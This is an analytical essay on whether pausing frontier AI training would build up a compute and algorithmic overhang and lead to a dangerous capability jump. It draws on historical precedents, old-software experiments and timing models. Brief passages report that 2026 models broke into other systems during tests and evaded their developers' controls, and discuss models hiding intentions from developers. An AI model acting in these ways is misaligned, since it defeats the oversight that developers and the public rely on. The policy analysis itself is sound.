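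Amodei wrote that AI developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely", and two of his five principles for legislation concern speed. One would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement, and the other would control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. UA.News reports that he considered two ways to control the pace. A law could limit the computing that companies use to improve capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without adequate safety measures. He prefers thresholds. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and did not suggest any himself.

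In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman also proposed capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing they had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can monitor what a model is doing. They also wanted "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They named no values and, as UA.News points out, did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

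Limits like these can create an overhang too. Suppose developers could increase effective compute fourfold a year, but the rules let them only double it. After three years, they could train with eight times as much as the rules allowed, and a sudden repeal would let them use all of it at once. A complete stop would have built up a 64-fold overhang over the same period, assuming hardware and research kept growing at the same rate in both cases.

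Thresholds at least divide the release into steps. If each threshold were four times the last, a developer with a 16-fold overhang would have to stop once on the way up and show that its safeguards were good enough. The size of each jump would depend on the spacing of the thresholds, not on how long developers had waited. But the steps could follow one another quickly, for instance if a company prepared its evidence for several thresholds in advance.

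The choice of measure would affect which gains accumulate. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a slightly different form of it is often called pretraining loss. Under a perplexity limit, a developer that found a more efficient way to pre-train would reach the permitted level with fewer chips but could not use the rest of the gain until the limit rose.

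A limit on loss would not stop improvements in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), notes that loss does not depend on this stage. Developers could therefore keep making models more useful and more dangerous while the loss stayed the same, which would shrink the overhang but weaken the limit. Labs also calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged, so their figures would not be directly comparable.

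Kaplan and Pachocki have each published their company's loss over time, and these curves could help show how large an overhang is in practice. Loss falls as models improve, so if several labs stopped large training runs and later resumed, outsiders could check whether the next models returned to the old curve or stayed above it. This check would still miss any gains from reinforcement learning.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement by stopping developers from using their latest models to train future ones for 60 to 90 days. This would restrict only one input to research, because human researchers and older models could continue. A single wait of this length could not produce a large overhang. Even if developers stopped everything for 90 days and stored all the progress they would have made, effective compute growing fourfold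 a year would rise by a factor of only 1.4.

For the same reason, it would not gain much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day version that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted wildly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude followed once recursive self-improvement took off, as he supposed for the sake of argument, the six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

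Dean and Larsen would limit the share of computing that goes into capabilities. IFP, an American think tank, similarly proposes incentives for companies to move computing and staff to new applications or to safety once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. A fixed share acts as a cap that rises as total computing grows. If a company cut capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent of its computing and its total computing grew fourfold a year, the amount available for capabilities would return to its earlier level after about ten months and then exceed it. The overhang from the restriction itself would stay at a factor of 3.3, because lifting the rule would at most restore the old share.

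Such a rule needs reliable records of what every chip is doing. Dean and Larsen want companies to log all their computing and publish the share used for each kind of work, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor to check it. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If a company allowed to use 20 percent of its computing for capabilities work hid another 6 percent, it would be using 30 percent more than the rule permitted.

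## Do technologies jump forward after a pause?

An overhang leads to a jump only if developers can quickly use their accumulated chips and methods once a pause ends. Nobody has paused frontier AI development long enough to test this, but wars, laws and treaties have interrupted other technologies, and what happened afterwards offers some evidence.

### Catching up or resuming

Stein-Perlman's two models for AI Impacts, in which labs either return to the old trend after a pause or resume at their old speed from where they stopped, make very different predictions. Suppose effective compute normally grows by a factor g each year and a pause lasts T years. After t more years, it has grown since the start of the pause by:

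catch-up model: g^(T + t)

resume model: g^t

If g is 4 and the pause lasts two years, the models' predictions differ by a factor of 16 for as long as the trend continues. The jump that critics fear happens only if the catch-up model is roughly right.

To decide between them, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done an equally large training run in 2018, about four years before OpenAI trained it. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the 2018 run would have been equivalent to a run with about an eightieth of the compute using GPT-4's methods. A lab coming out of a pause would have some of the newer methods, because research would have continued. But OpenAI probably learned part of what it knew by training GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a pause would prevent runs like those.

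Some problems appear only in large training runs, such as keeping thousands of chips working together for months while some of them fail. A lab that goes straight from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP meets these problems all at once, and a badly chosen setting wastes a hundred times as much computation as it would have at 10^26. Stein-Perlman considers the possibility that money spent on a run much larger than any before it would buy almost nothing. He doubts both this and the opposite extreme, that capability depends on computation alone.

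After a pause, labs would probably scale up in steps rather than in a single leap. Suppose a two-year pause leaves a 48-fold overhang in effective compute, as it might for a lab that kept buying chips at OpenAI's recent rate. If the lab won't risk a run with more than seven times the effective compute of its last one, it needs two runs to use the whole overhang. If each run takes six months, including preparation and study of the results, the lab would make more than a year and a half of normal progress in one year.

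A pause also weakens the feedback loops that Stein-Perlman lists, such as revenue from stronger models. But he mentions that a frightening new model can lead governments or companies to hold back further work, and a pause postpones that reaction. He expects the effects that speed up progress to be stronger overall, so losing them makes full catch-up less likely.

### Heninger's search for precedents

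In his 2023 study for AI Impacts, Heninger searched two collections of data for precedents for his thought experiment, a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and output over time. The other collection was 21 case studies that AI Impacts had made to look for sudden jumps in technological progress. Together they gave him several hundred graphs.

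He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. To count as an overhang, the pause also needed a cause outside the technology, and the later growth had to come from better inputs. An input could be anything the technology relied on heavily, such as engines for vehicles, steel for large structures or a country's general industrial capacity. He kept the definition loose to find as many examples as possible. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later legalised.

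His answer to whether there are examples of overhang is "No", although he found one that comes close.

### Land speed records

The Second World War halted progress on the land speed record in 1939. During the war, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Drivers set a new record in 1947 but made little further progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. The record then rose extremely quickly for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend before stalling again.

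This fits the idea of a hardware overhang, since the crucial input improved while the technology that needed it stood still. But the catch-up was incomplete, and it started about five years after jet engines came on the market. Heninger notes that few resources went into these records, with even the most expensive cars costing only millions or tens of millions of dollars. He thinks someone might have built a jet car earlier if the technology had mattered more. Under a legal pause, AI's importance could not lead anyone to start early, but it would mean that several rich companies were ready to start as soon as the ban ended.

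### Optical fibre and particle accelerators

The graph that looks most like an overhang shows the performance of optical fibre, which combines how much data a cable carries and how far. Progress paused, then quickly returned to the old trend and stayed on it for at least another decade. The pause happened because engineers ran into a harder problem. Most new generations of fibre needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain.

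Particle accelerators followed a similar pattern. Each design gave smaller and smaller improvements until physicists invented a new one, and then the energies accelerators could reach rose quickly again. Heninger excludes both technologies because no law or war interrupted their development.

The fibre case still shows that a field can catch up when several improvements arrive together. After a training pause, labs would have years of methods to try at full scale for the first time. But the fibre engineers' three changes worked in combination, and a lab would not know in advance which of its new methods would work together.

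### Prohibition, nuclear power and recombinant DNA

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. General industrial methods improved in those years, and producers in other countries kept making alcohol, so American brewers and distillers might have returned with much lower costs. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after the ban. He found that people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost, but consumption is a poor measure of cost, especially because the ban ended during the Great Depression.

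The restrictions on nuclear power are still in place, so it can only show what people expect to happen if they are lifted. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules drove up construction costs. Advocates of looser rules hope costs will fall tenfold, to their 1960s level. Heninger points out that a return to the old trend would make reactors a million times cheaper than they are now, which no advocate predicts. But he based the trend on only four years of data, from 1963 to 1966, and concedes that it probably would not have lasted. A reactor's materials alone cost far more than a millionth of its present price. The advocates' modest hopes are therefore weak evidence against partial catch-up.

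Some commenters on his study thought nuclear power was in fact an example of overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that the industry has mostly not built. One expected that if the rules changed, growth would be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and then faster.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is most useful as an example of how a pause can end. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to all experiments that combined DNA from different sources. It had no legal power to enforce the halt, but scientists complied. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with a ban on certain experiments and guidelines for the others. The National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding. Officials have since relaxed some of the rules,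 but the rules are still stricter than before 1974.

Belrose doubted that any government could manage an orderly exit from an AI pause. The biologists managed something like one, but it was easier for them because their halt was short and scientists themselves had called for it. Heninger does not measure whether research sped up afterwards.

### Why bans rarely end cleanly

Heninger's main explanation for the lack of overhangs is political. The coalition that wins a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is about to expire, and it has the advantage of defending existing law. The industry that opposes the ban has probably lost money and influence in the meantime. Even a party that campaigns on repealing a law often fails to do so, as the Republicans did with Obamacare after winning control of the government. When a ban does end, the rules that replace it are often stricter than those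 before the ban, as they were for recombinant DNA.

If he is right, an abrupt return to unrestricted training is unlikely, but the jump could still be large if it happened. He also cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff on American state referendums with close results, which found that only about 40 percent of the policies remained in force after a few decades. So many laws do end, and a pause that collapsed after ten years would release a much larger overhang than one that ended after a year. The political argument also applies only to laws, not to pauses that companies impose on themselves, such as OpenAI's in 2026, which it ended within weeks.

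Heninger's other main explanation is that capital and talent leave during a ban. Investors fund a new technology because they expect it to succeed, so a ban leads them to invest elsewhere. Venture capital might come back quickly once the ban ended. Skilled people would take longer, because students would have chosen other careers and experienced researchers would have found other jobs.

This seems less likely for a short pause in AI today, because labs could keep selling their existing models. A commenter on *against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, thought a pause would discourage people from entering the field only if it had lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue. Heninger also expects a pause to reduce demand for chips, but the effect would be small at first because final training runs use a small share of the world's chips.

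### How much the missing examples prove

Most of Heninger's graphs can't show whether a technology catches up after a pause, because nothing outside the technology interrupted its progress. For example, chess programs, one of the 21 case studies, were never banned, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since 1951.

Heninger describes only a few interruptions with outside causes. Land speed records partly caught up after one of them, the war. He has no cost data for Prohibition and no measure of later progress for recombinant DNA, and the restrictions on nuclear power are still in place. He also says that many of the graphs contain pauses followed by similar or slower growth. That would be stronger evidence, but he doesn't say how many of those pauses had outside causes.

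Despite his one-word summary, he still considers a hardware overhang plausible, but he thinks AI progress would more likely resume at the old rate or more slowly. The evidence supports his view that there is no regular historical pattern of catch-up, but it is too thin to establish that catch-up is rare after a ban ends completely and suddenly.

### Navies between the wars

Commenters' best counterexample was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which almost stopped the construction of new battleships. Aircraft kept improving while the treaty limited ships. The treaty expired in 1936, and war followed. By one commenter's count, the United States had seven large aircraft carriers when the war began and built 27 more by 1945.

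Heninger looked at figures for the total weight of each country's fleet, which seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. A naval historian persuaded him not to trust the figures, which were wrong by a factor of ten in places. The historian also argued that a fleet's size depends mostly on how much a country wants to spend given the international situation at the time. Another commenter similarly argued that the United States would have built a lot of ships in any war with Japan.

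The war makes it impossible to tell how much of the growth came from the end of the treaty. But unlike Prohibition, the treaty resembles an AI pause in that it restricted rival powers and let engineers keep improving a key component. Its members also looked for ways around it. Italy understated the weight of its ships, Britain exploited a loophole, and Japan eventually left. Heninger's argument about lasting coalitions applies less well to the treaty, because it depended on governments that had reason to fear each other.

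### When research continues

Heninger's hypothetical ban covers algorithms as well as large training runs, so his precedents are a better guide to an overhang from hardware alone than to one that combines better chips with new algorithms.

*against argument from overhang risk* argues against full catch-up on the grounds that a pause would reduce demand for every input to AI progress, including chip research, chip production, algorithms, supporting infrastructure and new staff. Some of this work has to happen in order, so developers might take almost as long to get through parts of the overhang as they would have without a pause. The writer would be less surprised by a sharp rise if a pause held back one input while all the others grew at full speed.

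A cap on large training runs is close to that exception. One commenter accepted the argument for a thorough halt to research but thought that a cap on the largest models alone would leave "90% of the problem". The commenter expected newcomers to use the pause to learn what the leading labs already knew, so more companies would be competing when it ended.

Another commenter calculated that developers could do a run 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause. This assumed a 64-fold gain from hardware, another 64-fold gain from algorithms, and spending that doubled each year. Those rates are very high. At Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth in performance per dollar, hardware would improve only 3.3-fold in three years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, and spending still doubled, the run would be about 700 times larger. Even this assumes that research continues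 at full speed and that investors keep doubling their spending on models that nobody is yet allowed to train.

### Does AI depend on one input more than other technologies?

A reader of Heninger's study on the AI Impacts blog suggested that AI might differ from most technologies because it may be limited mainly by computation, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. Most technologies advance only as fast as people solve problems within the technology itself, so cheaper inputs don't help them much.

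In a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large, because the field lacked good enough methods. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could get better at many practical tasks just by being bigger. Since then, by his account, better algorithms have been a bonus, though that may not last. A pause in 2011 would therefore have left little hardware overhang, but one today could leave a lot.

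Other computing fields depend heavily on hardware too. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) estimates that computing power explains between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in computer chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Steady improvement in all of these fields took exponential growth in computing power, as seems to be true of AI. They would be better comparisons than alcohol or reactors, but none of them has been paused.

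### Old software on new hardware

Researchers can partly imitate a pause by running old software on a new computer, which shows what hardware alone would add if nobody had improved the methods. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* with programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. They ran three old programs and three new ones on computers from 1999 and 2019, and gave each program 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of 200 problems the programs solved.

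| | Programs from 1996–2003 | Programs from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 37–73 | 77–106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 71–93 | 188–195 |

The oldest program, Grasp, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress let it solve only three more. Another old program went from 37 to 93. But on the new computer, no old program solved half as many problems as the new programs did.

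If research stopped completely and then resumed on much better hardware, the change would resemble the move from the top left of the table to the bottom left. If research continues and developers suddenly get to use both better hardware and better programs, the change resembles the far larger move from the top left to the bottom right. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of an AI pause, because the people who wrote the new programs could test them on modern computers all along. Fichte and colleagues also warn that other problems or programs might give different results.

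Chess programs show a similar pattern. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered prizes for such experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* In response, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), by the LessWrong user hippke, compares two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart. Good desktop computers became about eight times as fast in that period. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one. With eight times as much, it made up 30 to 50 percent of the difference in rating, depending on how the gap is measured. The games were very short, and hippke had not tested longer ones.

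In an earlier experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke ran modern software on simulated old machines. Stockfish 8 could play at Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, whereas IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat him in 1997. The better software was equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times more computation, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. Much of what programmers had learned would therefore have been useful without bigger computers, though the advantage shrank on the slowest machines. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* adds that on a typical 1997 computer, Stockfish 8 would have been rated about 3,000, compared with roughly 2,850 for Kasparov.

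These experiments measure the computation needed to run a program, but a training pause limits the computation used to build one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is more relevant to a pause because it compares training methods. At the scale of 2017 training runs, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design had grown to a factor of about 77. Researchers who had stopped updating their methods before the Transformer would have gained much less from later chips than everyone else did.

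A lab that stopped research today would be better off, because it would already have Transformers. In the paper's small experiments, newer Transformers beat the original kind by about the same factor at every size tested. If this holds for frontier models, today's methods would work well on much larger computers, and a hardware overhang in AI would be easier to turn into progress than the chess and logic programs suggest.

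## Is a pause followed by a jump more dangerous than no pause?

Even if a pause ends in a jump, its critics still have to show that the harm from the jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time. In the 2023 debate, Belrose made the fullest case that it does.

### Learning from each system before building the next

Belrose began by observing that people almost never get a complex system right on the first attempt. Software has bugs, cars have design flaws and AI models misbehave. Developers repeatedly watch what a model does, then choose and apply a correction. When each model is only slightly stronger than the last, they can use well-tested older models to help correct the new one. In a fast takeoff, the new model may be far more capable than its developers and every AI they trust, so they may never get the chance to correct it.

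Belrose noted that people on opposite sides of the pause debate accept this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to AI development, thinks the lethal danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. Sam Altman wants to limit how many problems developers must solve in one shot. She added that danger rises with the size of the jump, so even a moderately abrupt jump would be significantly worse than steady progress. She expected progress to be steady without a pause, because each increase in training computation brings a smaller gain than the last.

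That expectation looks less reliable now that AI is speeding up AI research. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates this research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger acceleration. If he is right, a fast takeoff is quite possible without any pause, and critics of a pause have to show that it would make the takeoff faster or more likely.

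### Safety research on older models

Belrose also argued that alignment research would stall without stronger models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thought most of this work achieved very little and some of it misled people. In her view, work on real language models brought much more progress. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic showed that training on human feedback could turn them into helpful and harmless assistants. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, in which false theories could survive because no experiment refuted them.

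Her baseline was GPT-4, which she thought was already so well aligned that it was hard to imagine a substantial improvement. Researchers who could study nothing stronger would have had little left to learn. A pause that began in 2027 would leave them much more to study, because the models of 2026 broke into other companies' systems during tests and found ways around their developers' controls. Her argument still partly holds, since some failures may appear only in models stronger than any that exist when a pause begins.

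Capabilities would also rise a little during the pause. Belrose pointed out that better chips make it cheaper to have an existing model try many answers to a problem, compare them and check its own work. She meant this as a criticism of pauses that don't restrict hardware. But these gains would also give safety researchers somewhat stronger systems to study and make the step up to the first new model smaller.

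The comparison also depends on how dangerous AI development is without a pause, and Belrose was optimistic about that. Developers can read and change every weight in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. She thought that if a model secretly planned to kill its developers, training would almost surely make such planning less likely. Commenters replied that a model could learn to behave well only in situations like those in training, and that researchers had no reliable way to tell such a model from one that behaves well everywhere. If Belrose is right, a pause would remove little risk, and even a modest danger from the jump could outweigh the pause's benefits.

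### A timeline with two levels

A simple timeline shows what each side has to assume. Let level A be roughly human-level AI, capable enough to help a lot with safety research, and level B be AI so capable that people could not correct a serious mistake in it. Suppose that without a pause, A would arrive at the start of 2028 and B at the start of 2030, and that the pause runs from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029.

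| | A arrives | B arrives | Time before A, from the start of 2027 | Time from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Pause, full catch-up | Start of 2029 | Start of 2030 | 2 years | 1 year |
| Pause, catch-up to ten months behind | Start of 2029 | November 2030 | 2 years | 22 months |
| Pause, no catch-up | Start of 2030 | Start of 2032 | 3 years | 2 years |

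With full catch-up, developers jump past A when the pause ends and reach the level they would have been at without the pause, so B arrives no later. Safety researchers gain a year before A and lose a year between A and B. The critics are right in this case if a year of work with A is worth more than a year without it, and there are good reasons to think it is. Stein-Perlman argues in a post for AI Impacts that time is most valuable near the end, when researchers have more powerful models and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like.

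With no catch-up, everything happens two years later. Researchers get two extra years before A and lose none of the time between A and B. Someone could still oppose the pause because of its cost or how it would be enforced, but not on the grounds that it shortens the time for testing.

The row in between uses the earlier result that, after a two-year pause with research at half speed and hardware improving at Belrose's rate, developers who used the whole overhang at once would still be about ten months behind where they would have been without the pause. The jump would carry them only two months past A. Researchers would gain a year before A and lose two months after it, so the pause would reduce the total value of their time only if a month with A were worth more than six months without it. B would also arrive ten months later. The critics' argument therefore holds only if developers catch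 up almost fully, and there is little historical evidence that they would.

The timeline shows years but not the number of steps. In the middle case, developers still make 14 months' worth of normal progress at once and never test the models they would have built along the way. Belrose would count that as a loss even though the time between A and B hardly changes. The loss is real, but most of the skipped models are weaker than A, and mistakes with those are easier to survive.

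### More chips when level A arrives

The last row keeps the time from A to B at two years, which assumes that having more chips does not make developers move faster after A. MacAskill's comment gives a reason to doubt this. He is unsure whether faster AI progress today is good or bad, but leans towards mildly good. He argues that if AI that can do AI research arrived sooner, it would have fewer chips to run on, so its self-improvement would be slower and would not go as far. Society would also recognize the danger earlier.

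A pause that covers only training has the opposite effect, because chips accumulate while A is delayed. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year and A arrived two years late, there would be about 11 times as many chips to run copies of A and their experiments. The step from A to B could then take much less than two years, even if developers had not caught up at all by the time they reached A.

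Better algorithms could speed up this stage as well. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* identifies the overhang in software efficiency as the biggest influence on how fast capabilities rise during an explosive takeoff. The model assumes that developers plan to use aligned AI systems to align and oversee more capable ones. This plan is less likely to work if capabilities rise too quickly at that stage.

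MacAskill still thinks it will be "extremely valuable" to have the option to slow AI development later, and he expects the explosion in AI research to be the central problem. He imagines that researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, already had human-level algorithms. The slow growth of computing power would then have limited progress, which he thinks would have been good. A commenter replied that AI would still have accelerated technology, including chips, and that this would have started before anyone had thought about alignment. People also need to know how to use the extra time that a slower takeoff gives them.

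### What the time before level A could buy

Supporters of a pause reply that in the years before A, safety researchers can study existing models, and governments can create regulators and work out how to verify an agreement. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. A pause is a form of restraint meant to allow more time for the other two. Belrose objects that both depend on having new models to study.

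Her objection applies less to work on restraint itself, because inspectors can practise checking data centres without any model stronger than today's. If governments used the pause to build a system that could verify a halt, they could call another one when A arrived. In the full catch-up case, an extra year before A could then be worthwhile by lengthening the time between A and B. But governments would have to be willing to pause again after watching capabilities jump at the end of the first pause.

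But Stein-Perlman thinks gradual progress also helps governments, auditors and standards bodies prepare for powerful AI. They may take the problem more seriously and write better rules after seeing a series of increasingly capable models in use.

How useful the time after A would be depends on how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is extremely hard. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to people who want to race ahead to avoid a hardware overhang. Their argument was that if the smartest AI always needed a large share of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of powerful AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "a pretty bad argument" and say racing is suicidal because people are too far from knowing how to align such systems.

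If they are right, two years of testing A would not make B safe, so halving that time would make little difference to safety. If alignment is easy, both a jump and ordinary progress are less dangerous. The overhang objection is strongest if developers can solve alignment by trial and error but would fail with too few trials.

### Could a pause last until people are ready?

Some supporters of a pause reply to the overhang objection that a pause that leads to a dangerous jump has failed. They argue that a proper pause would also restrict algorithms and chips, and would continue until there was broad agreement that developers could proceed safely. Under such a rule, the two-year pause in the timeline would instead last as long as safety research needed.

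Governments might still end a pause too soon. *We're not ready* considers a temporary ban on large training runs that does not restrict work on algorithms, post-training or hardware. The ban might end because developers found a new way to scale up that it didn't cover, because officials accepted protective measures that looked good but were insufficient, or because people decided that its supporters had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be much faster than it would have been without the ban, and the international race more intense.

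Matthew Barnett worried in the 2023 debate that a pause might never end. Governments might be afraid to lift a long pause if a jump would obviously follow. They could extend it repeatedly, and each extension would make the overhang larger and the next decision harder. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

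He offered precedents for both outcomes. Scientists soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Strict regulation can have the same effect as a ban. Building nuclear plants is still nominally legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

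The conditions for ending a pause could also be impossible to meet. Many safety researchers fear that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Matthew Barnett doubted that developers could prove within decades that this was not happening, if the law required them to. A rule that required only a low estimated risk would be easier to satisfy, but officials would have to decide how much risk to accept.

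Matthew Barnett accepted that a long pause would give people more time for safety research, philosophy and policy. He expected the benefits of each extra year to shrink as the easier work was finished, while harms such as surveillance and the loss of new medicines and wealth kept growing. He was much less sure about a brief pause. A commenter objected that most of the value of pushing for a pause comes from outcomes short of an indefinite pause, and that governments would almost certainly resume AI development before they accepted a global police state.

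Matthew Barnett's worry partly offsets Belrose's. If officials fear the overhang, they are more likely to raise the cap slowly, which prevents the jump. The most dangerous outcome is a long pause that ends suddenly against officials' wishes, for example because a rival country breaks the agreement. Fear of the overhang contributes to this risk by giving officials a reason to prolong the pause.

### Bostrom's case for pausing late

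*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence. It lists overhang as one of 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Bostrom gives the usual argument about a sudden jump after a pause, and adds that people would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker AI. In his more extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control them any more.

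He does not estimate how likely or harmful any of this would be, and his calculations leave out overhang. They compare the risk that superintelligence kills everyone with the deaths it could prevent. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by reversing ageing. On those numbers, building it immediately would increase average life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97 percent.

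Waiting can still be better if safety research is reducing the risk. In the simplest version of his timing model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19 percent. They would wait about eight months if the risk started at 20 percent, and a little over nine years if it started at 50 percent.

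A small extension of this model shows how much an overhang would have to raise the risk to cancel the benefit of a pause. Two years of safety progress at 10 percent a year would reduce a 20 percent risk to 16.2 percent. If the jump at the end of the pause multiplied that risk by 1.23, it would be back at 20 percent. If safety research cut the risk by 30 percent a year, the jump would have to double the risk to cancel the gain. Belrose in effect predicted slow safety progress and a large increase in risk from the jump, but nobody has measured either.

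Bostrom's more detailed model gives a reason to pause late. Until AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) exists, safety researchers can only study its predecessors. Once they have the real system, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

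The timeline supports part of this advice. If the two-year pause started when A arrived, at the start of 2028, researchers would have at least two years with A, even if developers fully caught up afterwards, and four if they did not catch up at all. But with full catch-up, developers would jump from A to B without building anything in between, which is what Belrose fears most. A late pause is therefore safer if it is short, because less overhang accumulates. If effective compute could grow fourfold a year, a six-month pause would leave at most a twofold overhang.

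Bostrom finds a pause by a leading developer alone relatively attractive, because it ends naturally when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only months apart, so such a pause would probably be brief. If the United States and China were level in AI, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

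He shares Matthew Barnett's concern about a pause that never ends, which he thinks could happen without anyone intending it. People might always prefer to launch a little later, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whoever is in charge at the time might also always be healthy enough to want to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad powers over timing.

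### Responses to Bostrom

Critics have mostly attacked the paper's moral assumptions. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that it ignores future generations and what people value besides their own well-being. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analogy with risky surgery has a social planner decide when to operate, without counting the patient's own preferences.

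Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this moral view as the whole truth, but was working out the consequences of one component of a more plausible view. His paper also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström still feared that policymakers would treat the results as a reason to hurry, regardless of the qualifications.

The weight of the overhang objection depends on how much future generations count morally. If they count fully, a few years' delay matters little compared with even a small change in the chance of extinction. Matthew Barnett cites Bostrom's earlier conclusion that a delay of over ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. On this view, the deaths that a long pause would allow are a much weaker reason to avoid it, but any risk added by a jump is a much stronger one. A pause that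 became permanent could also deprive future people of whatever superintelligence would have made possible.

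## Would pausing hardware as well remove the overhang?

A cap on training alone would not stop factories from making AI chips or companies from buying them. Proposals to restrict chips as well differ in what they would freeze, and some would leave most of the overhang in place.

### What each proposal would freeze

Senator Bernie Sanders has urged a moratorium on new data centres. On its own, this would leave all training legal, so developers could use every new method and every chip they had room for. It would slow AI development without creating much of an overhang.

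A moratorium combined with a training cap would shrink the hardware overhang but not remove it, because owners could put better chips into existing buildings. Suppose new chips do twice as much computation for the same power, and a lab replaces all its chips during a two-year pause. With research at half its normal speed, the overhang would be 6, compared with 19 for a lab whose computing keeps pace with worldwide chip sales. Companies could also build abroad or, if the law allowed it, finish sites they had already started.

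A hardware moratorium also restricts harmless uses of AI as much as training. A Semafor columnist discussing the AI Futures Project's proposal for a temporary pause pointed out that society needs more data centres to get the full benefit of the AI it already has.

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would enforce its cap on training runs by tracking chips and checking what they do. Under *Article VII* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), which covers chip use, owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors may also limit how fast chips communicate with each other. Barnett treats switching chips off as a last resort, because it would end the economic benefits of running existing models.

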